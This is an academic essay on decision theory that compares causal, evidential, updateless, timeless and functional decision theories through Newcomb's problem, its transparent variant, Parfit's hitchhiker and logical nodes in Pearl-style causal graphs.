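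Drawing a single node D̃ with physical arrows therefore assumes that the rule was in place before the forecast, that it lasts until the choice, and that an intervention changes it from the earlier time onwards. MacDermott and colleagues say that a causal agent who chose among rules would one-box in Newcomb-type problems with a predictor, because the physical and logical graphs are the same there. That is true of the one-node graph but not the two-node graph. The same ambiguity affects their proposed experiment, which would find the probabilities such an agent needs by randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents. Assigning rules before the predictor examines her subjects would measure do(D̃₀), and assigning them afterwards would measure do(D̃₁). Merging mechanisms from different times did no harm in the bandit problem, where the aim was to describe what an algorithm learns over many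 rounds, but in Newcomb's problem it determines whether the causal agent one-boxes. The single node would be easier to defend on a logical reading, where changing the rule changes it wherever anyone computes it, including in the predictor's model of the agent.

A causal decision theorist can accept the arithmetic but object that do(D̃) puts a value on a commitment the agent would have had to make earlier. Before the forecast, she would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to one-boxing, since the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would pay nothing to bind herself against smoking in the lesion problem, because that wouldn't remove the lesion. But once she is standing in front of the boxes, it is too late to bind herself. By this reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares note, a causal agent should modify herself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind but keep using it in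 any that have already begun. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept this and regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Committing in advance takes foresight and may cost money, but an agent can earn the million without it by being someone who will predictably one-box. They add that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if it advises people to abandon it at the first opportunity.

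Joyce argues that the causal agent ends up poor because Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Anyone can invent such a problem. A predictor might, for example, give money only to people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects from people, not to how they reach their decision, and that one-boxing is open to everybody.

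This answer makes the comparison of winnings fairer, but it doesn't refute the objection. The causal theorist agrees that an agent wins more if she was a one-boxer when the predictor examined her. But she denies that "I should now act as if bound" follows from "it was worth binding myself", and the answer assumes that it does. On the physical reading, then, the two sides agree about the results of both interventions on the split graph but disagree about which one a deliberating agent should use.

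### Whether an act is an intervention

It is also unclear whether do(D) correctly represents the agent's act, because an agent who acts may not be intervening in the technical sense. According to Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), the dispute between evidential and causal theorists is about this question.

The philosopher Reuben Stern reconstructs their argument in *The Chances of Choices*. Stern adds a node I to the predisposition graph, with an arrow into D. Nothing in the graph causes I, and it can set D to either value. Every path from I to the prediction contains a collider, at D or at U, so I is independent of the prediction as long as nobody has observed D or U. The agent then uses the ordinary evidential formula but conditions on I instead of D. The chance that the box is full stays at q, so she two-boxes for an advantage of $1,000. This is not quite Pearl's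 method, since do(D) is not conditioning on any event, but Stern notes in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that one can translate between the two.

Stern concedes that someone facing Newcomb's predictor has no reason to think she is intervening. A two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of everything else in the model, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening and choose as if she were. This is consistent, but an agent who follows it stakes a million dollars on a case she is almost sure she isn't in.

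Schwarz doubts that the necessary interventions always exist. If the agent's predisposition completely determines her act, and the predictor errs only by misreading that predisposition, then nothing else influences D and there is no event for I to represent. The same is true of the mechanised graph with a deterministic rule, where D̃ alone determines D. But the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that people want to use decision theory to program robots, and almost nobody thinks robots have a freedom that escapes prior causes.

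Even if something does break the connection, it may not help the agent choose. Schwarz imagines random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles that sometimes make her take one box. Technically these are interventions on D, because they are independent of her predisposition. But she doesn't control them, and they don't respond to what she believes or wants, so learning that one is about to occur gives her no basis for choosing.

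Another difficulty arises when the agent is unsure of the chances. Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026) describes two meteorologists, one of whom is right about the weather in two distant cities. Jim gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and Kim gives each 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a probability of 0.6 for bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, her confidence in Jim rises to two-thirds and her probability for bad air to about 0.67, even though the events are causally unconnected. Schwarz applies the same reasoning to an agent's own interventions. An agent might be equally confident in two hypotheses, one on which her intervening and some outcome both have a chance of 0.9, and one on which both have a chance of 0.1. Conditioning on her intervention then raises the probability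 of the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82. Conditioning on interventions was meant to stop her from acting on correlations that aren't causal, but here it can lead her to do so.

Earlier work by Stern avoids this by calculating each act's expected utility separately under each causal hypothesis, then averaging the results using the agent's current credences. Schwarz at first thought that this made interventions unnecessary. If the hypotheses are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each, even for someone who conditions on the act itself rather than on an intervention. This calculation is close to the causal decision theory that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed without causal graphs.

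After talking to Stern, Schwarz withdrew part of this conclusion in *IDT again*. If a causal model gives the box's contents a probability of 1, the contents no longer vary with the prediction, so the arrow between them is idle, and standard causal models exclude idle arrows. Keeping the arrow would require unorthodox conditional probabilities that already include the causal facts. An orthodox model has to treat Newcomb's problem as a single hypothesis with a known success rate, and then two-boxing again depends on the act being an intervention. Schwarz thinks it can hardly be one, because the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen her decision, whatever it is. He ended up more sceptical about using causal models in decision theory at all.

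Stern tries to rescue the approach by adding requirements for a choice to count as genuine. One proposal, chance transparency, requires the agent to be certain of the chance that she will choose each option. Her choice then can't favour one hypothesis about the chances over another, which removes the difficulty that the meteorologists illustrate. Chance transparency doesn't help an agent who already knows something about the effects of her choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight, which could result from her smoking or from a dangerous genetic condition. Birth weight is a collider, and she has in effect observed it. Deciding to smoke would now lower her credence in the genetic condition, though it can't affect the baby's genes.

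For such cases Stern suggests chance indifference, which requires every option to have the same chance of being chosen, together with a different way of updating on foreknowledge. In Newcomb's problem, if both options have a chance of one half and neither depends on the forecast, no predictor can be right about genuine choices more than half the time. So if a predictor has a 99% record, most of the people she predicted must not have been genuinely choosing. Stern allows that his conditions may be too demanding, and that the original requirement that a choice be an intervention may be too. In that case, he says, the interventionist approach would provide a new argument against causal decision theory.

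## Choosing a rule when the prediction can be seen

The mechanised graph of Transparent Newcomb is the graph of the original problem with the observation arrow P → D added. The agent now needs one response to a full box and another to an empty one. D̃ contains both, so it is now more than another name for her predisposition.

### Four rules

Two acts and two observations give four deterministic rules. The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so P̃ depends on that response alone. The box is full with probability 0.99 if she would one-box on seeing it full, and with probability 0.01 if she would two-box. Intervening on D̃ gives these results:

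| Decision rule | Chance of a full box | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| One-box only if full | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always two-box | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box only if empty | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

"One-box only if full" beats "always one-box" by $10 because the agent collects the $1,000 in the one case in a hundred where the predictor is wrong. She can't do this with an opaque box, so she can expect at most $990,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts the gain in favour of functional decision theory, since a good theory should do better with more information. "One-box only if full" also beats "always two-box" whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

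Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same figures by a slightly different method. Their agent has seen a full box and intervenes only on her response to a full box. She assigns probability r to two-boxing if the box were empty. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 + $10r and two-boxing $10,010 + $990r, and setting r to 0 or 1 gives the four values in the table. They say that choosing a single response and choosing a whole rule give different results only in problems with several agents.

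These figures all assume a single node D̃ that was already in place when the predictor examined the agent. Suppose instead that the agent can change only the rule she follows when she chooses, and that the predictor examined her when her rule was "one-box only if full". Switching to "always two-box" then raises her expected utility from $990,010 to $991,000, because the prediction does not change.

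### Two changes to the calculation

The table averages over full and empty boxes, but the agent may already be looking at a full one. Suppose she intervenes on her rule and also conditions on what she sees:

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃), P = full]

"P = full" means the predictor has forecast one-boxing and filled the box. Given this observation, both rules that one-box on a full box are worth $1,000,000, and both rules that two-box on it are worth $1,001,000, so she two-boxes. D̃ influences her payoff through the path D̃ → D → U, which determines whether she gets the $1,000, and through D̃ → P̃ → P → U, which affects whether she gets the million. Observing P blocks the second path because it is a chain through P.

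Nor does it help a causal agent to drop the observation while still intervening on her act. As in the opaque version, the box is then full with the same probability q whichever act she considers, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She needs both changes:

| Intervention | Given a full box | Without the observation |
|---|---|---|
| do(D), one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000q |
| do(D), two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
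| do(D̃), best rule that one-boxes on a full box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| do(D̃), best rule that two-boxes on a full box | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

MacDermott and colleagues define updatelessness by this pair of changes. An updateful agent compares acts and conditions on what she has observed, while an updateless agent compares decision rules and does not condition on it. For agents who intervene, the two queries are:

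- updateful: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
- updateless: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Evidential agents use the same queries with conditioning in place of do.

An evidential agent can get most of the benefit from the second change alone. Suppose she thinks each of the four rules is equally likely to be hers and ignores what she sees. Conditional on one-boxing, the box is full with probability 1.98/2.98, so one-boxing is worth about $664,000. Two-boxing is worth about $21,000. She therefore one-boxes, even when the box is empty, because she has chosen an act rather than a response to each observation. Choosing a rule would gain her the extra $10.

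MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing D̃ instead of D matters if the agent keeps conditioning on her observations. This is plausible for evidential agents, but the original Newcomb's problem is a counterexample for causal agents. The agent in that problem has no relevant observation to stop conditioning on, yet she switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when do(D̃) replaces do(D), as their own comparison of the theories shows.

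People had stated versions of updatelessness before anyone put it in a mechanised graph. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes a "cohesive" decision theory, in which an agent ranks strategies by

CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(w : s) u₀(w), summed over possible worlds w.

A strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. P₀ and u₀ are her initial probabilities and utilities, and P₀(w : s) is the probability of w supposing she follows s. The formula makes the same two changes, replacing acts with strategies and current beliefs with initial ones. It does not specify how the rest of the world varies with s. In a mechanised graph, the arrow D̃ → P̃ represents how the predictor varies with s.

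An object-level graph has no node for the rule, so an agent using one has to describe updatelessness as a separate procedure, such as choosing a policy or declining to update her beliefs. If the graph includes the rule as a node, D̃, she can describe updatelessness as a property of her query. Updateful and updateless agents then share the same graph and probabilities, and differ only in which variable they set and which variables they condition on.

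The query is easy to get wrong. When Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate their agent's response to a full box, their printed formula conditions on the observation "full", which would make her two-box. Their arithmetic instead averages over both observations, as their theory requires.

### The argument from precommitment

Someone who follows EDT or CDT can work out in advance that she will two-box if she sees a full box, so she expects to find an empty box 99 times in 100 and to win $11,000 on average. If she could bind herself before the forecast to leave the $1,000 behind when the box is full, she would expect $990,010, so binding herself is worth up to $979,010 to her. As in the original problem, she can get the same result without binding herself if she predictably leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees a full box. The updateless query identifies this act because it ranks rules from the position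 of someone who has not yet looked.

Meacham imagines a predictor who makes a forecast before the agent is born, so that no commitment by the agent could influence it. A causal agent then has no reason to commit to one-boxing. An evidential agent still does, as long as she hasn't seen what is in the boxes, because committing is evidence that they contain more money.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, because she one-boxes when she can't see into the box and two-boxes when she can. By the figures above, the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to leave her worse off. The updateless agent meets this standard, since seeing the box is worth $10 to her.

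Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take the agent to the city only if she expects to be paid $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. An agent who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who would refuse has an expected loss of $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as the gap between "one-box only if full" and "always two-box".

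Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, and perhaps to the feeling that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. If people are responding to that feeling, their intuition about the hitchhiker gives less support to one-boxing, because nobody has done the agent a favour by filling a box.

A defender of EDT or CDT can reply that these losses show only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne make this reply about other cases in which standard decision theory leads agents to disaster. Meacham rejects it because giving an agent the power to bind herself adds options and so changes the decision problem. Her success in the new problem doesn't excuse her failure in the original one. The excuse would work if every theory failed without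 binding, but cohesive decision theory succeeds without it.

Acting as if bound to a strategy can also go wrong when the agent isn't bound to it. In Meacham's example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so she should go according to cohesive decision theory, even though she doubts that she would stay sober there. The updateless query has the same limitation, because under do(D̃ = d̃) the agent follows the whole rule. This does no harm in Transparent Newcomb as long as the agent reliably follows her rule.

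Schwarz objects to a broader version of the argument, which says that one-boxers do better overall because their disposition matters only in Newcomb problems, on the grounds that it might matter elsewhere too. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They call such a case unfair because the payment depends on how the agent would behave in some other problem. Schwarz's objection counts against adopting a disposition for life without knowing which predictors one will meet. It has less force against an agent who knows that she is about to face only Transparent Newcomb.

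### Leaving a visible $1,000

The obvious objection to updatelessness is that the agent can see the million, nothing she does will remove it, and she could also take the $1,000 beside it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, sets out the dominance argument: whether the agent learns that the million is there or that it isn't, she ends up $1,000 richer by taking the extra money. He reports that Arntzenius calls people who one-box here "insane". Even Meacham lists one-boxing here among the counterintuitive results of the evidential form of cohesive decision theory.

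Greene replies that the answer depends on what an experimenter would vary. If the experimenter varies acts and holds fixed everything that acts don't cause, two-boxing earns more in both versions of Newcomb's problem. If the experimenter instead varies the theories that agents follow, and lets the predictor examine each agent, those whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. Greene thinks this second experiment explains why so many intelligent people favour one-boxing even when they can see the money. But the experimenter assigns theories before the forecast, so the result doesn't show that someone who sees a full box should leave the $1,000.

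Another complaint, that the updateless agent ignores what she sees, is partly mistaken. Her rule gives different responses to different observations, and under the best rule she takes the $1,000 when the box is empty. But she doesn't use the observation to decide which rule is best. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their agent, while looking at a full box, imagines that if she two-boxed she would probably have seen an empty one. They reply, as in their earlier objection to do(D), that a causal agent also imagines impossible things.

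The updateless and updateful agents can both appeal to winnings, but they compare winnings across different groups. The updateless agent considers all the agents the predictor examines. In that group, those who one-box only if the box is full win $979,010 more on average than those who always two-box. The updateful agent considers only the agents who see a full box, among whom the two-boxers win $1,000 more.

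The disagreement is harder to dismiss when the visible loss is large. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* discusses a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor, now long dead, has left an agent two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. The left box is either empty or holds a bomb that would burn her slowly to death. The right box would cover her living room in glitter, which would take hours to clean up. Suppose the predictor errs with probability e, and planted the bomb if and only if they expected the agent to take the right box on seeing it. An agent whose rule is to take the left box regardless burns with probability e, while one who would take the right box on seeing a bomb has to clean up glitter with probability 1 − e. If burning is a million times worse than cleaning, the updateless agent prefers the first rule whenever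 e is less than about one in a million, even though it requires her to take the bomb in the rare case where she sees one.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of conclusion in a blackmail case. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she pays $1,000, but makes the threat only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, an agent who refuses loses $900 on average, while one who pays loses $1,000. The updateless agent therefore refuses, even after she has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Her reasoning is consistent, but it gives an updateful agent no reason to agree. An updateful agent can accept that refusing was the better rule to have and still want to act on the fact that the threat has arrived.

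### Forecasts that cannot come true

These comparisons depend on exactly what the predictor forecasts. In some versions of the problem, she fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will one-box, and this prediction is not conditional on what the agent sees. The forecast then depends on the act, so the graph needs an arrow D → P as well as P → D. These form a cycle, which a Bayesian network can't contain.

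The rule "one-box only if empty" creates a problem beyond how to draw the graph. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, she fills the box, and the agent takes both. If she forecasts two-boxing, she leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box. Either forecast is wrong, so the predictor can't be 99% accurate about an agent who follows this rule.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the contradiction doesn't depend on causation. Suppose we require only that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of cases where she two-boxes. She one-boxes exactly when the box is empty, so the first condition can hold only if she never one-boxes. But then the box is never empty, which violates the second condition, so no probability distribution satisfies both.

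"One-box only if full" has the opposite problem, because either forecast would come true, so even a perfect predictor could make either one. A forecast of one-boxing leads to a full box and one-boxing, and a forecast of two-boxing leads to an empty box and two-boxing. This rule resembles a game with two solutions in deterministic rules, like the one between the drivers who want to keep to the same side of the road, while the other rule resembles a game with none.

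Meacham repairs the problem by restricting who may play. He bars anyone whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, which excludes "one-box only if empty". When either forecast would come true, he assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, instead let the forecast depend on the rule, by having the predictor forecast the agent's response to a full box. With a perfect predictor, the two repairs give different payoffs:

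| Decision rule | Meacham's restrictions | Forecast of the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | May not play | $0 |

With the stingy predictor, "always one-box" is the only rule that earns the million, so the agent must also be disposed to leave the $1,000 when the other box is empty. Meacham's restrictions keep the ordinary meaning of "she predicts that you will one-box", but the modeller has to rule out a disposition that a person could have and add a tie-breaking assumption that affects which rule is best.

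Letting the prediction depend on the decision rule avoids both problems. The arrows D̃ → P̃ → P → D form no cycle, so a modeller can combine any table for the prediction given the rule with any table for the decision given the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues turn this into the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on her decision.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor of this kind for the opaque version of the problem. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which one-boxes with probability p, and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where α is the predictor's accuracy. The formula also covers agents who randomise. At α = 0.99, the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.99 for an agent who always one-boxes and 0.01 for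 one who always two-boxes. At α = 0.5, the forecast no longer depends on the policy. In the experiment, the learning agent consistently found the best policy at each level of accuracy.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), predictors respond to a few samples of what the agent's policy would do, so they don't need to read the whole rule. In Transparent Newcomb, such a predictor could run several simulations of the agent facing a full box. Its forecast would still depend on D̃, but less precisely.

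With this repair, "99% accurate" no longer describes how often forecasts match acts. Suppose the predictor reads everyone's response to a full box correctly 99% of the time. For people who always one-box or always two-box, her forecasts match their acts in 99% of cases. For people who one-box only if the box is full, the forecasts always match, because a mistaken forecast of two-boxing leads to an empty box and then to two-boxing. For people who one-box only if it is empty, the forecasts never match. An agent who knows only how often forecasts have matched acts therefore can't infer the probabilities for D̃ → P̃. She also needs to know which rules the earlier players followed, or to have some other evidence of how the predictor works.

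The modeller must also decide which response the predictor forecasts, because "predicts that you will one-box" is ambiguous. If the predictor fills the box when she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it empty, the expected payoff of "one-box only if full" falls to $10,990. The best of the four rules is then "one-box only if empty", at $990,990.

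## Logical variables in Pearl-style graphs

In Newcomb's problem, the arrow D̃ → P̃ can stand for a physical process, because the predictor examines the agent before making a forecast. Two agents who run the same program in separate rooms may have no such process connecting them. To represent the relationship between them, some decision theorists add logical variables, which are nodes whose values are mathematical facts, such as what a given program returns on a given input.

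### A node for an unknown answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky used such nodes in timeless decision theory, which he outlined online in 2009 and described at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010). His example has two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has checked both machines transistor by transistor. She knows the product is either 669186 or 669168, but she hasn't worked out which. The calculators will display their answers at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them.

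An ordinary causal graph gives the wrong answer here. The factory that made the calculators is a common cause of their internal states, and each internal state causes a display. The observer has inspected both states, which blocks every path between the displays, so the graph implies that the displays are independent. She assigns each number a 50% probability on each screen, so independence would mean a 25% probability that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. But she knows this can't happen unless a machine breaks. As Yudkowsky points out, she might pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, but she wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket worth $100 if the displays disagree in this way.

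Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow into each display. The displays become the two ends of a fork, and inspecting the hardware does not block the path between them through the product. People cannot observe the product directly and learn it only from a physical system that they believe computes it, such as a calculator or a person with a pencil. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) adds that the displays can be noisy evidence of the product. If three calculators multiply 123 by 456, and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086, an observer will trust the majority.

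A graph of a dice throw doesn't need a node of this kind, because an observer who has fully inspected the conditions of the throw can learn nothing more about the result from distant events. But if she has fully inspected a calculator, she can still learn its answer from another calculator, because she hasn't yet worked out what her own information implies. Yudkowsky uses the arrows to represent the observer's uncertainty, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He denies that the product is an extra object that acts on transistors.

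This is a good argument for including the node in a Bayesian network. Surgery on the node needs further justification, because the arrows must then also represent what would change under an intervention, and nobody can intervene on the product of two numbers.

Timeless decision theory requires graph surgery because it treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a mind running on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy, runs the copy, and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. In the graph, both choices have arrows from Andy's state at 7 a.m. and from a logical node for the output of his decision process. Andy evaluates his options by setting the logical node. If he sets it to "one-box", the copy one-boxes too and he gets $1,000,000, while setting it to "two-box" gets him $1,000.

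Yudkowsky supports this graph by describing Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand such games. When Bob sees a player take one box, he confidently predicts that the box will be full. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which the player's choice has no connection to the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should consider himself a special case. Bob could answer that predicting and choosing require different graphs. Yudkowsky also separates these tasks, saying that someone can use his diagrams to assign probabilities without adopting his decision rule.

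Before doing the surgery, the agent also conditions on the state in which her deliberation begins. An example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* shows why this might help. An infection makes people fond of cats. Being free of it is worth $100, and petting a healthy cat is worth $1. The agent has a 10% chance of being infected, or 20% given that she pets the cat. Surgery on the act gives an expected value of $91 for petting and $90 for abstaining. This correctly favours petting, but people who pet the cat get only $81 on average. If the agent first conditions on her fondness for the cat, and this raises the probability of infection to 20%, the same surgery gives $81 for petting and $80 for abstaining.

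### Actions, innards and outputs

Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) classifies agents by the node on which they do surgery. One kind of agent varies its action, as in causal decision theory, and two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Another varies its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. It one-boxes, because different circuitry would have led the predictor to a different forecast. A third varies the output of the algorithm it runs, as in timeless decision theory, and also one-boxes.

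In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an innards agent cooperates only if having cooperative circuitry would physically cause the other player to cooperate. An algorithm-output agent also cooperates if it thinks the other player is probably running the same algorithm, even when neither can examine the other.

Salamon's two kinds of agent correspond to two ways of reading the mechanism variable D̃. D̃ can be read physically, as a fact about how the agent's brain or computer is wired, so that setting it affects only what that wiring causes. It can also be read logically, as a fact about what the agent's program does, so that setting it affects every system that runs or represents the program. The correspondence is only approximate, because two different circuits can follow the same decision rule and a single output is only one entry in a rule.

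The physical reading also requires choosing the moment from which the agent's circuitry is imagined to differ. A commenter on Salamon's post imagined a predictor who only looks at whether people have a red or a blue dot on their foreheads, because the dots have always matched their choices. Someone replied that an innards agent might one-box even here. The agent imagines that its circuitry had been different since some earlier moment. If that moment came before the predictor learned the pattern, people like the agent might have caused the predictor to learn a different one. This is the same ambiguity as between the rules D̃₀ and D̃₁. An algorithm's output has no date, so an algorithm-output agent doesn't have to choose a moment, but it must still judge whether the predictor's policy depended on reasoning about agents like itself.

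Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object to treating an action as a single basic node. In an accurate description of a computer making a choice, many transistors produce the action together. A modeller can draw a boundary around part of the machine and call its output "the action", but this gets harder if the agent runs on several machines at once. The simplification may also leave out something important. If some choices take more computation than others and the machine might overheat, it is unclear how the agent could take this risk into account using a graph with one node for the action and none for the transistors. Soares and Fallenstein think some graphical model could probably handle such cases, but say it is not obvious how.

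Replacing the action with a logical output solves only part of this problem. An agent spread over several machines still has one output for a given input. But overheating depends on the work it takes to reach the output, and that work isn't part of the output or the decision rule. The innards agent is the best placed of Salamon's agents to consider it.

Soares and Fallenstein also object that causal surgery ignores logical constraints. If two identical deterministic agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can't choose differently, yet an agent who intervenes on her own action holds the other's fixed. The connection can be much weaker than identity, as in their example of an AI system whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

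### Subjunctive dependence and the formula for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory around this kind of connection. They say that the behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both systems compute it. If two calculators add 6288 and 1048, anyone who sees 7336 on one can expect to see it on the other, barring a fault. Similarly, an agent's act and an accurate forecast of it both depend on what her decision function returns.

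A shared history could explain why two calculators on Earth agree, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might discover arithmetic independently and still build calculators that agree. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays depends on its output both causally and subjunctively.

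An agent who follows FDT supposes that her decision function returns a different output, changes everything that subjunctively depends on that output, and holds the rest fixed. To formalise this, Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator true(φ), which takes any mathematical sentence φ and updates the agent's probabilities to describe a situation in which φ holds. One could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. The agent, who has probabilities P and observation x, would then choose the act a that maximises

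E[U | true(FDT(P, x) = a)].

Nobody knows how to define this operator in general. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by giving the agent a graph G, which already shows how a change in one logical variable would affect everything else. She can then reuse Pearl's do:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[U | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a)]

Here argmaxₐ picks out the act with the highest value. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how anyone could find G.

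FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the formula. On the left, it is the act the agent chooses. On the right, the underlining marks it as the name of the node in her model that represents the output of the calculation she is doing. Her model therefore contains a variable whose name includes a description of the model.

This self-reference is harmless for two reasons. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows how to build a program that contains and uses an accurate description of itself, so the model doesn't need to contain an endless series of nested copies. The agent can also use the node's name without knowing its value. She sets the node to each available act in turn, compares the expected utilities, and returns the best act. A commenter under Salamon's post warned that an agent that only tried to predict its own output would be right whatever it answered. The formula avoids this because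 the agent selects an output by its expected utility, not by whether it would confirm a prediction.

### Supposing the impossible

If a decision function returns "one-box" on a certain input, it is logically impossible for it to return "two-box" on that input, just as it is logically impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything other than 7336. So when an FDT agent considers what would happen if she chose an act that she won't choose, she is reasoning with a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible.

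Even ordinary false suppositions need a rule for what follows from them. Salamon borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that nobody heated. If "if A then B" means only that A is false or B is true, then "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would have melted" is true, but so is "if someone had heated it to 150°F, it would not have melted". Pearl's surgery distinguishes the two by specifying what to hold fixed. The problem is worse for counterpossibles, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. An agent who reasoned freely from "my function returns two-box" could prove both that the box is full and that it is empty.

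*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives an example of how free inference can go wrong. Suppose an agent knows that she always picks the most valuable option, that option A6 is worth 6, and that another option is worth 7. She can infer that if she chose A6, it would have to be worth at least 7. Timeless decision theory uses surgery to block this inference. The agent sets the node for her choice and deletes the equation that normally determines it, so she can't reason backwards from the choice to the values that would have justified it.

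Once the agent has a graph, surgery therefore makes a counterpossible calculation as easy as any other. But the result depends entirely on what the graph already contained. Supposing "two-box" makes the box probably empty if G has an arrow from her function's output to the forecast, and otherwise has no effect on the box.

Counterpossibles also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that do(D) makes an agent imagine impossible things. They compare do(D) to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336, but they ask their own agent to imagine that the sum itself is different, which is also impossible.

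Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2010 that a timeless agent imagines a logically inconsistent world for every option except the one she takes. His defence is that she doesn't yet know which worlds these are. A causal agent, by contrast, knowingly imagines that one computation gives different outputs in two places. A commenter under Salamon's post similarly said that all of an agent's options are possible as far as she knows.

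This defence works for an agent who is still undecided, but it is weaker for one who can foresee her own conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent is almost certain she will one-box, because FDT agents obviously do. They consider the objection that she should then take both boxes, since she is also 99% certain that the million is there. They reply that she could two-box only if her function returned something else, in which case the forecast would also be different. This reply follows from her graph, but the only uncertainty that Yudkowsky's defence can still rely on is the small chance that further thought will change her mind.

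Yudkowsky and Soares see the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, mostly about how other people's predictions would change if her output changed. These points give some reason to think useful shortcuts exist. However, a mathematician who assumes a conjecture is false is often looking for a contradiction, while an FDT agent needs her supposition to remain usable even if she could find one.

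Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a variant, FDT′, that seems to avoid counterpossibles. The agent asks "What if I made my decisions using a different function?" instead of "What if my function returned something else?" Her actual function d evaluates how well she would do with each function on a list of functions other than itself, then outputs the same act as the best one. Supposing that she runs another function f is not contradictory, since her brain could have worked differently.

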